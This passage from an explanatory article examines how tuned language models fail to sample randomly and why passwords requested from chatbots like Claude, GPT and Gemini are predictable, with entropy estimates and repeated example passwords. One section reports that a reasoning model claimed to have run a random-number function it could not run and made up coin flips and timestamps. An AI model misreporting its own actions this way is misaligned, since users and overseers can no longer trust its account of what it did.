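West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek, which is similar to choosing a password that an attacker will try to guess. In each round, the model chose one of seven hiding places, and a program that could read the model's token probabilities searched the most likely one. The program had one guess per round, so its success rate is the guessability at one guess. It would find a perfectly random hider in one round in seven, or about 14 per cent. It found the larger base model in 24.5 per cent of rounds and Meta's tuned version of the same model in 69 per cent.

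Rock-paper-scissors gave a similar result. An opponent that countered the model's most likely move beat the larger base model in 49 per cent of rounds and Meta's tuned version in 67 per cent. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, so an attacker could do better by waiting for those rounds.

### Which stage of tuning does it

Preference training was the first suspected cause of mode collapse. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a Conjecture post by a researcher known as Janus, applied the term to OpenAI's language model text-davinci-002. The term came from work on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model that often has the same problem. When Janus asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. An older base model, davinci, had an almost flat distribution with a slight lean towards 42.

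In the post, Janus originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trains a chatbot on scores from a reward model, but later added a correction after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. Janus also acknowledges in a footnote that davinci probably wasn't the base model for text-davinci-002, which further weakens the comparison.

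A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, explains that OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated sample answers, a form of supervised tuning. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF but did not show the fixation on 97. However, the follow-up tested only a few prompts, and a reader who had written a lot of poetry with both models commented that the RLHF model was much narrower.

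Later studies tried to separate the stages of tuning more carefully. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduced diversity both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) followed a series of models through a controlled tuning process. They distinguished the diversity of the next token from that of finished outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based tuning affected the two differently.

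Conjecture's post retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, about a model that the company accidentally overtrained to sound positive. Whatever the prompt, its stories ended up at a wedding party. The endings of such a model's stories could be very predictable even if the wording before them varied considerably.

Karouzos and colleagues compared the base Olmo 3 model with a version trained on worked answers from two other models. When writing stories, the trained version scored higher than the base model for variety of wording (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower for variety of meaning (0.20 versus 0.54). Having the trained version answer without reasoning first did not restore the lost variety on most tasks, so the reasoning format wasn't the cause.

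The last training step for both tuned versions of Olmo 3 was reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Its effect, like that of DPO, depended on how much diversity was left. Averaged over 15 tasks, it restored 4 per cent of the base model's diversity of meaning in the version that had already lost most of it, and removed another 5 per cent in the other version. On one set of school maths problems, it removed 37 per cent in the latter.

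Some of the drop in diversity is an improvement, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. They found that 38 per cent of the drop remained on a set of short programming tasks, and 83 per cent on instructions with strict formatting requirements. A request for a password has very few wrong answers, so if tuning narrows the results, there is little gain in accuracy to offset the loss of diversity.

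The Llama comparisons don't identify one training stage as the cause either. For lists of ten numbers from the smaller models, West and Potts report chi-squared values that worsen from 14 for the base version to 52 after supervised tuning, 101 for the DPO version and 129 for the full recipe. At the larger size, the base version scored worst, at 29, and the three Tulu versions scored between 18 and 23.

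### Base models are uneven too

Even without tuning, a language model is not a safe random generator. When picking a number from 1 to 30, the base version of Qwen3 8B answered 17 a fifth of the time, giving it 2.3 bits of min-entropy, compared with 4.9 for a fair choice. Tuning made this much worse, reducing min-entropy to less than 0.1 bits. For numbers from 1 to 100, the most common top answer across base models was 50, which is easy to guess.

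Base models can also fail to answer. The distribution from Mistral 7B's base model looked almost perfectly uniform over the numbers 1 to 30, but the model produced a valid number and then stopped in under 3 per cent of cases, so Ansari excluded it.

A long password can remain strong even if the model slightly favours some characters. Suppose a model draws 16 characters independently from a set of 70, and the most likely character at each position is 1.35 times as likely as in a uniform draw. OLMo 2 favoured its most common number by this factor before tuning. The password's min-entropy falls from 98 bits to about 91, which is still ample. If the factor is six, as in Qwen3 8B's base version, it falls to about 57 bits.

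The characters in a real base model's passwords may not be independent, and the model may also give common human passwords such as 123456. Ansari tested only integers, and West and Potts tested numbers, games and poems, so their experiments can't show how often a base model would give common passwords or how much tuning would change that.

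## Random numbers, coin flips and PINs

Researchers use open models to compare base and tuned versions directly. But most people who ask a language model for a random number use a commercial chatbot, and its maker usually keeps the base version private. Researchers can still ask the chatbot the same question many times and count the answers.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, which appeared in July 2026, tests random choice in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Researchers at the South Korean university KAIST asked the model for a uniform random choice in five formats, making 200 separate calls for each at a temperature of 1. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls. For a number from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97 per cent. It answered heads in 85 per cent of coin flips, and its most common letter was G,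 at 47 per cent. When asked for a decimal between 0 and 1, it gave only values from 0.27 to 0.76.

Ruling out the most common answer didn't make the choices much less predictable. When the researchers banned 42 for the range 1 to 100, GPT-4o never gave it, but 52 per cent of its answers were 37, so anyone who knew about the ban could guess 37 and be right about half the time. The ban raised min-entropy from about 0.4 bits to 0.9, whereas a uniform choice has 6.6. With 7 banned, 3 made up 71 per cent of the answers. Letters were more spread out, with K at only 16 per cent when G was banned.

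The researchers also put the 1-to-100 request to five other tuned models, again 200 times each:

| Model | Most common answer | Share of answers | Different numbers given | Min-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 | 1.6 |
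| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 | 3.2 |
| Fair generator, for comparison | none | 1% each | about 87 | 6.6 |

GPT-5.4 did far better than the older GPT-4o, though its favourite still came up eleven times as often as it should have. Newer models are not reliably better, however, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time. (Two hundred identical answers don't prove that the model never gives another number, but they make it unlikely that it does so in more than about 1.5 per cent of calls.)

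### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

GPT-4o did no better when the prompt spelled out the probabilities. The researchers asked it to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The percentages affected only which single answer the model gave. When they asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4, GPT-4o always gave 1.

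Asking for a 70/30 mixture of A and B made the output more one-sided. A's score was 6.5 units higher than B's without the instruction and 14.75 units higher with it.

The same model can describe these distributions almost perfectly when the prompt states the probabilities. In one version of the test, GPT-4o only had to repeat the probability of each option from the prompt, and an ordinary program made the draws. Averaged over five tasks, the total variation distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the prompt didn't contain the answer. When GPT-4o estimated the distribution of responses directly, its distance from the real one averaged 0.22. When it answered as 100 simulated respondents, one call each, the distance was 0.46.

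Describing a distribution is easier for a model than sampling from it, because a description has one right answer. If the distribution is 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, a model that always gives its top answer can describe it well. To sample from it, the model has to give different replies to identical prompts, in the right proportions. Training that scores one answer at a time can't penalise wrong proportions, because either A or B is acceptable as a single reply. The researchers suggest scoring groups of answers instead, though they didn't test this.

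A model that reasons through a sampling procedure in its own text still has to make up the random number. The standard procedure divides the line from 0 to 1 among the options, so that A covers 0 to 0.7 and B covers 0.7 to 1, then picks a random point, u, and returns the option that covers it. This works if u is uniform. In 200 attempts at the 70/30 task, however, GPT-4o's values of u all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it followed the procedure correctly and answered A every time. On two of the other tasks, its answer matched the option given by its own u in only 38 and 20 per cent of attempts.

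Reasoning models that cannot run code have the same difficulty. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) examined the reasoning that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers. In more than 60 per cent of cases, the model proposed using a random-number function in Python, and it often wrote that it had run the function, although it could not. About 60 per cent of cases involved imaginary dice, coins, a spinner or numbers in a hat, and about 30 per cent used the date or time. One response made up a time of 3:14:23 p.m. and took the remainder of 23 divided by 5, which is 3.

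Another response described seven coin flips, read them as a binary number and arrived at 74. Even with real coins, this method would give each number from 72 to 99 twice as often as any other. More seriously, the model had made up the flips. Each of these schemes moves the random choice to an earlier point in the text, where similarly lopsided token probabilities determine it. A long chain of reasoning contains many separate draws, which could in principle spread the answers out. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes considered about 40 candidates and took several minutes, yet Coronado-Blázquez found that it usually reached similar conclusions.

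### One list or a thousand conversations

Some earlier studies suggested that language models could sample quite well, but they often used batch generation, in which the model gives all the numbers in one response. This is a much easier test than generating one number in each of many independent calls.

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (January 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, including a uniform number between 0 and 1, a biased coin and the bell curve. Each model generated 1,000 values per distribution in a single response and another 1,000 in separate calls. The researchers then used a standard statistical test to check whether the values fitted the distribution. With single responses, GPT-4o did best, passing on six distributions, while the median model passed on one. With separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed on none, and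 Llama 4 Scout passed only on the biased coin.

With 1,000 values, such a test can reject a generator that is only slightly off, so the pass rates alone don't show how far off the outputs were. Zhao and colleagues measured this more directly, as the average distance the values would have to move to match the target distribution. For a uniform number between 0 and 1, a generator that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. GPT-4o scored 0.02 in a batch and 0.16 in independent calls. For the biased coin, where 70 per cent of tosses should have been 1, seven of the 11 models scored about 0.3 in independent calls, roughly what a model would score by giving 1 every time.

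The results differ because a model can see its earlier answers within one response, so after several high numbers a low one can become more likely. In independent calls, every request starts from the same text and therefore from the same probabilities, with nothing to balance against. Zhao and colleagues write the expected error after N such calls as

E(N) = Δ + O(N^−1/2)

The first term, Δ, is the distance between the model's distribution and the target, and making more calls does not reduce it. The second term is sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of calls grows.

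Balancing becomes less effective in very long lists. Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 for lists of up to 2,000 values, and the fit improved at first but got worse beyond about 1,000. They attribute the decline to small errors that accumulate as the model continues from its own output.

A list that fits its target perfectly may still be useless for security if its order is predictable, which these tests don't check. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o wrote ten lists of 20 values for each of five tasks, and the proportions were almost exactly right. But on three of the tasks the values came in the same order in all ten lists, and on the other two the order was nearly the same. The coin lists also tended to alternate between heads and tails. GPT-4o was in effect describing the distribution again by writing the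 right number of each value. When the researchers asked for a list of just one value, the output collapsed as badly as before.

When someone opens a new chat and asks for one PIN, the model has no record of the PINs it has given other people, so it can't avoid repeating them. Independent sampling is therefore the right way to test a generator of secrets. A varied list of 20 PINs in one response doesn't show that separate requests will produce different PINs. Asking for ten and choosing one isn't much safer if the list is always the same, because an attacker can request the same list and will need at most ten guesses.

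The same thing happens when the random choice is a small part of a larger task. Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, one per call, with instructions to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 55 per cent of its questions and at A in under 5 per cent. GPT-4o put it at B in 47 per cent. A password that a model writes while setting up a server is a choice of this kind, because it is a small part of the task and the model has no access to the passwords it wrote elsewhere.

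### Coins, integers and PINs in different languages

A model's favourite answer can change with the language of the request. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (June 2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues gave seven commercial models 200 tasks that called for a random choice. They repeated each task 50 times at a temperature of 1, with explicit reasoning turned off. Their main measure is Shannon entropy divided by its maximum, which is 1 when the answers are evenly spread and 0 when they are all the same.

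GPT-5.1 gave heads 84 per cent of the time in English, close to GPT-4o's figure, and 54 per cent of the time in Chinese. In Spanish, it gave one side 98 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same side every time in Chinese and an exact 50/50 split in Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave tails in English and gave heads 90 per cent of the time in French. With only 50 tosses per set, the milder results are weak evidence of bias. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as Kimi K2.5's 36/64 in English in about one of every 15 such sets.

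For whole numbers from −10 to 10, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.73 in English and 0 in Chinese, where it gave the same number all 50 times. Testing it only in English would have given no reason to expect this collapse. The English score is equivalent to an even choice among about nine of the 21 numbers, so Zheng and colleagues are generous in calling it nearly uniform. A perfect generator would typically score about 0.93 in 50 draws. Doubao Seed 1.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus both scored above 0.80 in English, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a single number in each language.

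Four-digit PINs are the closest these studies come to real credentials. A thief who gets three tries at a random PIN succeeds 0.03 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues report only the index for PINs, without saying how often each PIN came up, so the exact success rate against their models is unknown. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, the index is low enough to set a minimum. It was below 0.27 in both English and Chinese, and 0.27 is the entropy of an even choice among only 12 PINs:

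10,000^0.27 ≈ 12

With entropy that low, the three most common PINs must make up at least a quarter of the model's answers.

The real share is probably higher. Under the published formula, 50 draws can't score above 0.42 even if they are all different, yet Zheng and colleagues report scores of up to 0.99 for PINs, so they must have scaled these results differently. If they divided the entropy by the maximum possible for 50 draws, an index below 0.27 means that the three most common PINs made up at least about 80 per cent of Claude's answers. Either way, a thief who had sampled the model first would succeed many hundreds of times as often as against random PINs.

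Most of the other models scored above 0.87. Zheng and colleagues describe this as near-perfect uniformity and suggest that a large number of options can partly prevent collapse. Fifty draws are too few to establish this when there are 10,000 options. If a model gives one PIN 2 per cent of the time, that PIN will appear about once in 50 draws, so it won't stand out. But an attacker who knows about it will succeed within three guesses at least 2 per cent of the time, which is more than 60 times as often as against random PINs. A few hundred calls would be enough to expose that PIN, because in 300 calls it would appear about six times, while few others would appear even twice.

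### Temperature, language and human habits

Coronado-Blázquez made the broadest check of whether settings matter, with 75,600 calls to six models from early 2025 or before, most of them small enough to run on a single computer. The study asked each model for a number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, in seven languages and at six temperatures from 0.1 to 2, with 100 calls per combination. The model and the prompt language both made a significant difference. Coronado-Blázquez attributes the effect of language to patterns in each language's training text.

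Translation also changes the wording, though, and wording affects the answers even within one language. The KAIST researchers asked four open models survey questions, such as where they lived or what job they had, using either one fixed wording or ten paraphrases. The paraphrases made the pooled answers considerably more varied, while changes to spacing and punctuation made almost no difference. An attacker therefore gains something from knowing the victim's language and likely phrasing.

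Raising the temperature has a limited effect on how random the numbers are. Coronado-Blázquez notes that many models keep returning similar numbers even at temperatures meant to encourage variety. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o-mini added nonsense after the number in 10 to 15 per cent of calls. Zhao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. For independent uniform numbers, the distance between GPT-4o's output and the target distribution fell only from 0.18 to 0.16, and for Google's Gemma 3 from 0.21 to 0.14. At 1.2, all five of GPT-4o's attempts at a batch were unreadable for three of the 15 distributions.

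Coronado-Blázquez concludes that the models reproduce human biases. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning offers some support, as it often ended with a number picked on "instinct" and cited well-known choices such as 42 and 73. Such numbers are common in people's writing, and 42 is the most famous because of a joke in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Human habits may also explain why so many models answer 7 when the range is 1 to 10.

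Human preferences are a poor explanation for the other results. If the models were all copying the same preferences, they should agree much more closely on a favourite number from 1 to 100, but their favourites are 42, 47, 53, 73 and 1. DeepSeek V3.2's favourite, 1, doesn't seem like a number a person would think of as random. Human habits also don't explain why Kimi K2.5 gives a range of integers in English and only one in Chinese.

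Tuned models also repeat answers more than a population would. Two hundred people asked for a number would bring different habits to the question, so a model that imitated them faithfully would give a spread of answers. Asking a tuned model 200 times is more like asking one person who forgets each answer before giving the next. Many of the favourites may have come from human text, but that doesn't explain why one of them makes up nearly all the answers. Tuning is the more likely reason, because base models' answers were much more evenly spread when Ansari asked them for numbers.

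## Passwords requested from chatbots

A chatbot that picks a number from 1 to 100 has only a hundred possible answers, so some repetition is inevitable. But there are about 3 × 10^29 possible 16-character passwords drawn from 70 letters, digits and symbols, so a chatbot that chose even roughly evenly among them would practically never give the same one twice.

Irregular sent the request "Please generate a password." to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, 50 times each, starting a new conversation every time. It reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which leaves out the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own apps, so app users may get different passwords. The coding agent that wrote the test scripts set the temperature to 0.7, a common value, and the researchers didn't notice at first.

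Irregular published all 150 passwords, so anyone can count the patterns. (GPT-5.2 usually offered several passwords at once, 135 in all, and its list contains only the first from each reply.)

| Model | Different passwords in 50 | Copies of the most common one | Length | Shared openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 18 | 14 to 16 | 26 begin with `G7$kL9#m` |
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | 2 | 16 to 24 | 20 begin with `vQ7!mZ2` |
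| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 1 | 14 to 18 | 15 begin with `kP9` and 11 with `K#7v` |

Claude produced `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` most often. Three other strings came up twice and 26 came up once. All 50 passwords contained L, 9, m, 2, $ and #, while most letters of the alphabet never appeared. Irregular also noticed that Claude avoided the asterisk, perhaps because it formats its replies in Markdown, where an asterisk has a special meaning.

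Gemini never gave the same password twice, but two of its passwords, `kP9#vL2!mX7*qR5$` and `kP9#vL2!mX7*qR4$`, differ in only one of their 16 characters. Two random strings would essentially never be this similar. Irregular writes that almost half of Gemini's passwords start with K or k, but 41 of the 50 do.

TechRadar's *Don't trust AI to come up with a strong new password* describes a request for 16-character passwords with symbols, numbers and mixed-case letters. The prompt Irregular published has none of these conditions, and 17 of Claude's 50 passwords are shorter than 16 characters. A more specific request could well have led the models to repeat different passwords.

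### The missing repeats

Irregular says that the lack of repeated characters in Claude's passwords would be very unlikely if they were truly random. That is true of the list but not of a single password. A random string of 16 characters from a set of 70 has no repeats with probability

(70/70) × (69/70) × (68/70) × … × (55/70) ≈ 0.16

so about one random password in six looks like this. The chance that 50 random passwords of the same lengths as Claude's would all avoid repeats is about 1 in 10^38. GPT-5.2's list has no repeats either, and Gemini's has a single one, a second 9 in one password.

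A reader of Schneier's post on the study objected that randomness doesn't require repeats, since a well-shuffled pack of cards has none. Another replied that a password generator puts each card back before drawing the next. Ordinary generators do work that way, but avoiding repeats by itself barely weakens a password. A program that shuffled the 70 characters and dealt out 16 would lose less than 3 of its 98 bits of entropy, and its passwords would still be excellent. The lack of repeats is good evidence that Claude isn't drawing characters evenly, but its passwords are weak because it uses the same few characters in nearly the same order.

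### Why strength meters approve

Irregular ran a password from Claude through several strength meters. Some, including the password manager KeePass, rated it at around 100 bits, and the strength estimator zxcvbn gave a cracking time of "centuries". The Sky News article *Are you using an AI-generated password?* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that one online checker estimated a password from Claude would take 129 million trillion years to crack.

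These meters look for dictionary words, common formats and uneven use of characters, and a single password from Claude has none of these faults.

Some meters reject chatbots' passwords, though not necessarily for the right reason. In April 2025, the security company Kaspersky (2025) reported a test of 1,000 passwords from ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek. Alexey Antonov, who leads one of its data science teams, scored them with a machine-learning program he had developed the year before. The program rated 88 per cent of DeepSeek's passwords, 87 per cent of Llama's and 33 per cent of ChatGPT's as too weak to withstand a sophisticated attacker. The press release recommends a password manager that Kaspersky sells, and it doesn't give the model versions or the exact threshold for failure.

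One of its criticisms is that the models often left out digits or special characters, in 26 per cent of ChatGPT's passwords, 29 per cent of DeepSeek's and 32 per cent of Llama's. A perfectly random generator would leave them out about as often. With Irregular's set of 70 characters, including ten digits and eight symbols, about 36 per cent of random 12-character strings and 22 per cent of random 16-character strings lack digits, symbols or both. Such omissions may break a website's rules, but they are not evidence that the passwords are predictable. By contrast, all 50 of Claude's passwords have both digits and symbols.

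*Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025) also scored generated passwords with its own strength measure. It found that each model had distinct patterns. Three older open models, Dolly, LLaMa and Falcon, produced more weak passwords, probably because they reused obvious ones.

Kaspersky's program therefore found passwords that looked weak, while Irregular found strong-looking passwords that kept recurring. A newer model could do much better than its predecessors on Kaspersky's test, yet its passwords could be no harder to guess for someone who has sampled its output.

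### The 27-bit estimate

Anthropic doesn't let users see Claude's log-probabilities, so Irregular estimated the entropy of Claude's passwords from the list. At each position, it counted how often each character appeared and applied the formula for Shannon entropy. The first character was G in 52 per cent of the passwords, k in 18 per cent, g in 14 per cent, and x, T, j and K in 4 per cent each:

−0.52 log2 0.52 − 0.18 log2 0.18 − 0.14 log2 0.14 − 4 × 0.04 log2 0.04 ≈ 2.08 bits

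A character chosen uniformly from 70 has 6.13 bits of entropy, so a random 16-character password has about 98 bits. In the generated passwords, the other positions range from about 0.5 bits, for the second and sixth characters (nearly always 7 and 9, respectively), to about 2.8 bits, for the thirteenth. The total is about 27 bits, the figure Irregular gives.

Adding the positions together is only correct if they are independent. Otherwise, the sum counts some of the same uncertainty more than once, because for any string

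H(X1, X2, …, X16) ≤ H(X1) + H(X2) + … + H(X16)

The characters in Claude's passwords depend strongly on one another. The seventh character was always $ when the third was #, and the fifth was always L when the fourth was k. The seventh character adds 1.3 bits of entropy to the sum, but only about 0.2 bits remain once the third is known.

The most frequent password consists of the most common character at each of the 16 positions. If the positions were independent, its probability would be the product of those characters' frequencies, or about 1 in 1,900. It made up 18 of the 50 passwords, nearly 700 times that rate.

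Irregular mentions a better measure, the distribution of each character given all the characters before it. For this list, that calculation gives about 4 bits. This estimate is too low because a sample of 50 passwords cannot give more than log2 50, or 5.6 bits, even if the generator is perfect.

The repeats allow a rough estimate of the entropy. Apart from the favourite, the list has 32 passwords, which form 496 possible pairs, and three of those pairs match. If Claude had drawn these 32 evenly from M strings, an average of 496/M pairs would match, so three matches suggest an M of about 165, or 7.4 bits. Including the favourite, the estimated Shannon entropy is about 6 bits.

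The real figure is probably higher, because Claude surely produces some strings more often than others, and many rare strings would add entropy without adding matches. But to reach 27 bits overall, the passwords other than the most common one would need to average about 41 bits. That is possible in principle, but nothing in the list suggests it.

None of this matters much to an attacker who starts with the favourite. Its share of the list gives a min-entropy of

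log2(50/18) ≈ 1.5 bits

so one guess would open 36 per cent of accounts with passwords made in this way. Fifty draws leave a fair amount of uncertainty, and the true share could be anywhere from about 23 to 51 per cent. That corresponds to a min-entropy between 1 and 2.1 bits, which is hopeless for a password at either end.

An attacker who goes on to try all 30 distinct strings in the sample should find about 48 per cent of new passwords from the same set-up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a rule that estimates the chance of the next draw being new as the share of the sample that appeared only once. Here 26 of the 50 passwords appeared only once, so about 52 per cent of new passwords should be new strings and the other 48 per cent should match strings already in the sample.

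ITPro's *Using AI to generate passwords is a terrible idea, experts warn* gives the 27-bit figure as the strength of AI-generated passwords in general. The figure applies to one model at one temperature, and it overstates the strength of that model's passwords.

### The 20-bit estimate

OpenAI provides log-probabilities for GPT-5.2, but only for the five most likely tokens at each step. Irregular requested one more response and examined its first password, the 20-character string `V7m#Qp4!zL9@tR2^xN6$`. Each character was essentially one token.

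At each step, Irregular took the five visible probabilities, grouped the remaining probability into a sixth category and calculated the entropy. The first character had the most, at 2.19 bits. Most of the others had less than 1 bit, so they were easier to guess than a coin toss. At the fifteenth character, the model had a 99.7 per cent probability of choosing 2. Irregular gives that character's entropy as 0.004 bits, but this seems to be the surprisal of the 2 alone. The entropy of a 99.7 to 0.3 split is about 0.03 bits, though the difference does not affect the total. The 20 characters had about 20 bits of entropy altogether, compared with over 120 for a random string of that length.

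This method is better than counting characters by position because each probability already accounts for the characters before it, so nothing gets counted twice. If Irregular had repeated the calculation for many sampled passwords, with every token visible, the average would have converged on the true Shannon entropy.

A result based on one password depends on which password came up. This one began with a capital V, whereas 44 of the 50 passwords in the earlier list began with a lowercase v. The frequencies in that list give the first character an entropy of about 0.6 bits rather than 2.19. The lower temperature of 0.7 explains part of the gap. The reply's opening sentence may explain some of the rest, since it varies between runs and can change the probabilities of the text after it.

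Counting the unseen tokens as a single outcome, by contrast, lowers the entropy estimate. For the first character, these tokens had a combined probability of 18.7 per cent, and spreading that evenly over the other 65 characters would add about 1.1 bits. The possible error is smaller for later characters, because the visible tokens usually cover nearly all of the probability.

Irregular concludes that an attacker could guess the password in about a million tries, since 2^20 is about a million. That would follow if the model chose evenly among a million strings. But then only about one in 860 samples of 50 passwords would contain a duplicate, and GPT-5.2's list contains one. A single duplicate is weak evidence, but it suggests that GPT-5.2 gives some passwords much more often than once in a million requests, and others so rarely that an attacker would need far more than a million guesses to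 find them.

There is no comparable estimate for Gemini 3 Flash. The list shows obvious patterns, but they aren't enough to work out how many guesses it would take to crack the model's passwords. Knowing that a 16-character password starts with `kP9` reduces an attacker's search by 18 bits, which would leave about 80 bits if the other characters were random. The near-identical strings show that they aren't, but a much larger sample would be needed to measure how far from random they are.

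### Does a higher temperature help?

Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most common password from the list of 50 in all ten runs at a temperature of 0 and in two of the ten runs at 1. Irregular concludes that the distribution at 1 doesn't seem significantly different from the one at 0.7.

Ten runs are too few to show whether raising the temperature made the favourite password rarer. They would contain two copies or fewer about a quarter of the time if the favourite's true share had stayed at 36 per cent, and two or more about as often if it had dropped to 10 per cent. The favourite may therefore have become much rarer, but even at 10 per cent the min-entropy would be only 3.3 bits.

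Two of the other eight passwords, `G7$kL9#mP2xQ!vN8` and `G7$kL9#mQ2xP!vN4`, were already in the list from 0.7. An attacker who had collected that list's 30 strings would have guessed four of the ten new passwords, even though the list came from a different temperature. That 40 per cent is close to the 48 per cent that Turing and Good's rule predicts for the original setting. Comparing the two lists is also a fairer test than counting repeats within one list, because the attacker hadn't seen the new passwords being generated.

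### From bits to break-ins

Irregular's warning that a standard computer could crack such a password in seconds assumes an offline attack on a simple hash. At ten billion guesses a second, an attacker could try all 134 million possibilities for a 27-bit password in about a hundredth of a second. Even with a hash a million times slower, this would take less than four hours.

An attacker's first guess at a password from Claude succeeds more than a third of the time, because Claude's passwords aren't equally likely. Irregular's headline figure of 27 bits corresponds to 134 million equally likely passwords, so an attacker limited to 100 login attempts would succeed in only about one in 1.3 million attacks. The figure therefore exaggerates the security of Claude's passwords most when login attempts are limited, which Irregular's warning doesn't cover.

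The attack needs no new technique, because password crackers have long tried dictionary words and common patterns before random strings. Irregular points out that they could add the passwords that models generate most often to the strings they try first. This is especially easy with a stolen database, because an attacker can try a few thousand such strings against every account with very little computation.

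Guessing on a login page is less attractive, because the attacker usually doesn't know which accounts have a password from Claude. In the RockYou leak of 2009, about 0.9 per cent of users had the password 123456. For Claude's most common password, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, to be an equally good first guess, about 2.5 per cent of all accounts would need a password from this model and prompt, which is surely far above the real share. But many services now reject 123456, and few if any are likely to reject Claude's password. An attacker who has reason to think that a particular person or company uses Claude to generate passwords has a much better chance of guessing correctly.

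Graeme Stewart of Check Point, another security company, seems about right when he tells Manthorpe that the problem is "avoidable, high-impact when it goes wrong" but doesn't mean that everyone is about to be hacked.

### Other runs and newer models

Manthorpe also describes a different set of 50 passwords that Irregular generated with Claude. It contained only 23 different strings, and the most common, `K9#mPx$vL2nQ8wR`, appeared ten times. The article doesn't name the version of Claude. It may have been an older one, since Irregular's study gives a similar opening, `K7#mP9`, as typical of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

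News reports have repeated both results, sometimes as if they came from the same experiment. NDTV reports the figure of 23 different passwords, and ITPro reports 30. The number of different passwords is a poor guide to security, as these two sets show. The most common password makes up 20 per cent of the set with 23 different passwords and 36 per cent of the set with 30. The set with 23 therefore has the higher min-entropy, at 2.3 bits, and an attacker's first guess is less likely to work against it.

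Sky News says that it verified the research. In the check that Manthorpe describes, Claude's first answer to a request for a password was `K9#mPx@4vLp2Qn8R`. Its first six characters match those of the most common password in Irregular's set, but the full passwords differ. This supports the claim of a pattern but doesn't show how often whole passwords repeat.

Irregular found one model, Gemini 3 Pro, that warned against using the password it gave, because the password had been "processed through servers". That is a reasonable privacy concern, but it might lead a user to conclude that the same model running on a private computer would produce a safe password. According to NDTV, Google says that its AI systems aren't designed to generate passwords, although Manthorpe lists Google among the companies that declined to comment.

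No one seems to have published a repeat of Irregular's experiment on models released since mid-2026. ATV's *Nikada ne tražite od ChatGPT-a ovu uslugu* still presents the set with 23 different passwords as new research. The models have changed a great deal since February, so it would be wrong to assume that the same passwords are still the most common, or even that any one password still accounts for a third of the answers.

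The available evidence comes from much smaller tests. *AI si vždy z čísel mezi 1 a 10 vybere 7*, published by the Czech technology site Root.cz in October 2026, describes asking six models for a number between 1 and 10, in Czech and in English. All six, including GPT-6, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 7 in both languages, with reasoning switched on where possible. At least in this simple task, the newer generation's choices are still predictable. This doesn't establish that GPT-6 would also favour a particular password.

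A reader of Schneier's post tried Claude Sonnet 4.6 soon after the study appeared and couldn't get it to repeat a password. But the first 50 passwords all began with a capital letter. If characters were drawn uniformly from a set of 70, that would happen in about one in 10^21 such batches. When the reader complained, Claude produced a more varied set. It then wrote a short Python program using the `secrets` module, which takes its randomness from the operating system, so the program's passwords don't depend on which characters the model tends to pick.

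## Passwords and keys that coding agents write into software

A coding agent is a language model connected to a programmer's computer, where it can edit files and run commands. Unlike a chatbot without tools, an agent that makes up a password could have run a command to generate a random one. For example, `openssl rand -base64 24` takes 192 bits from a cryptographic random generator and prints them as 32 characters.

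When someone tells a coding agent to build a booking site, the agent fills in the database password, the key that signs login tokens and the key that other programs use to connect. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot for a password, this user may never think about them, and Irregular points out that more and more people run such code without reading it.

### Running a generator or making up a string

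Irregular asked several agents for a password, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini-CLI, Cursor and Antigravity. It describes individual runs and says what each agent "typically" or "sometimes" did, but it gives no counts, so readers can't tell how often each behavior occurs.

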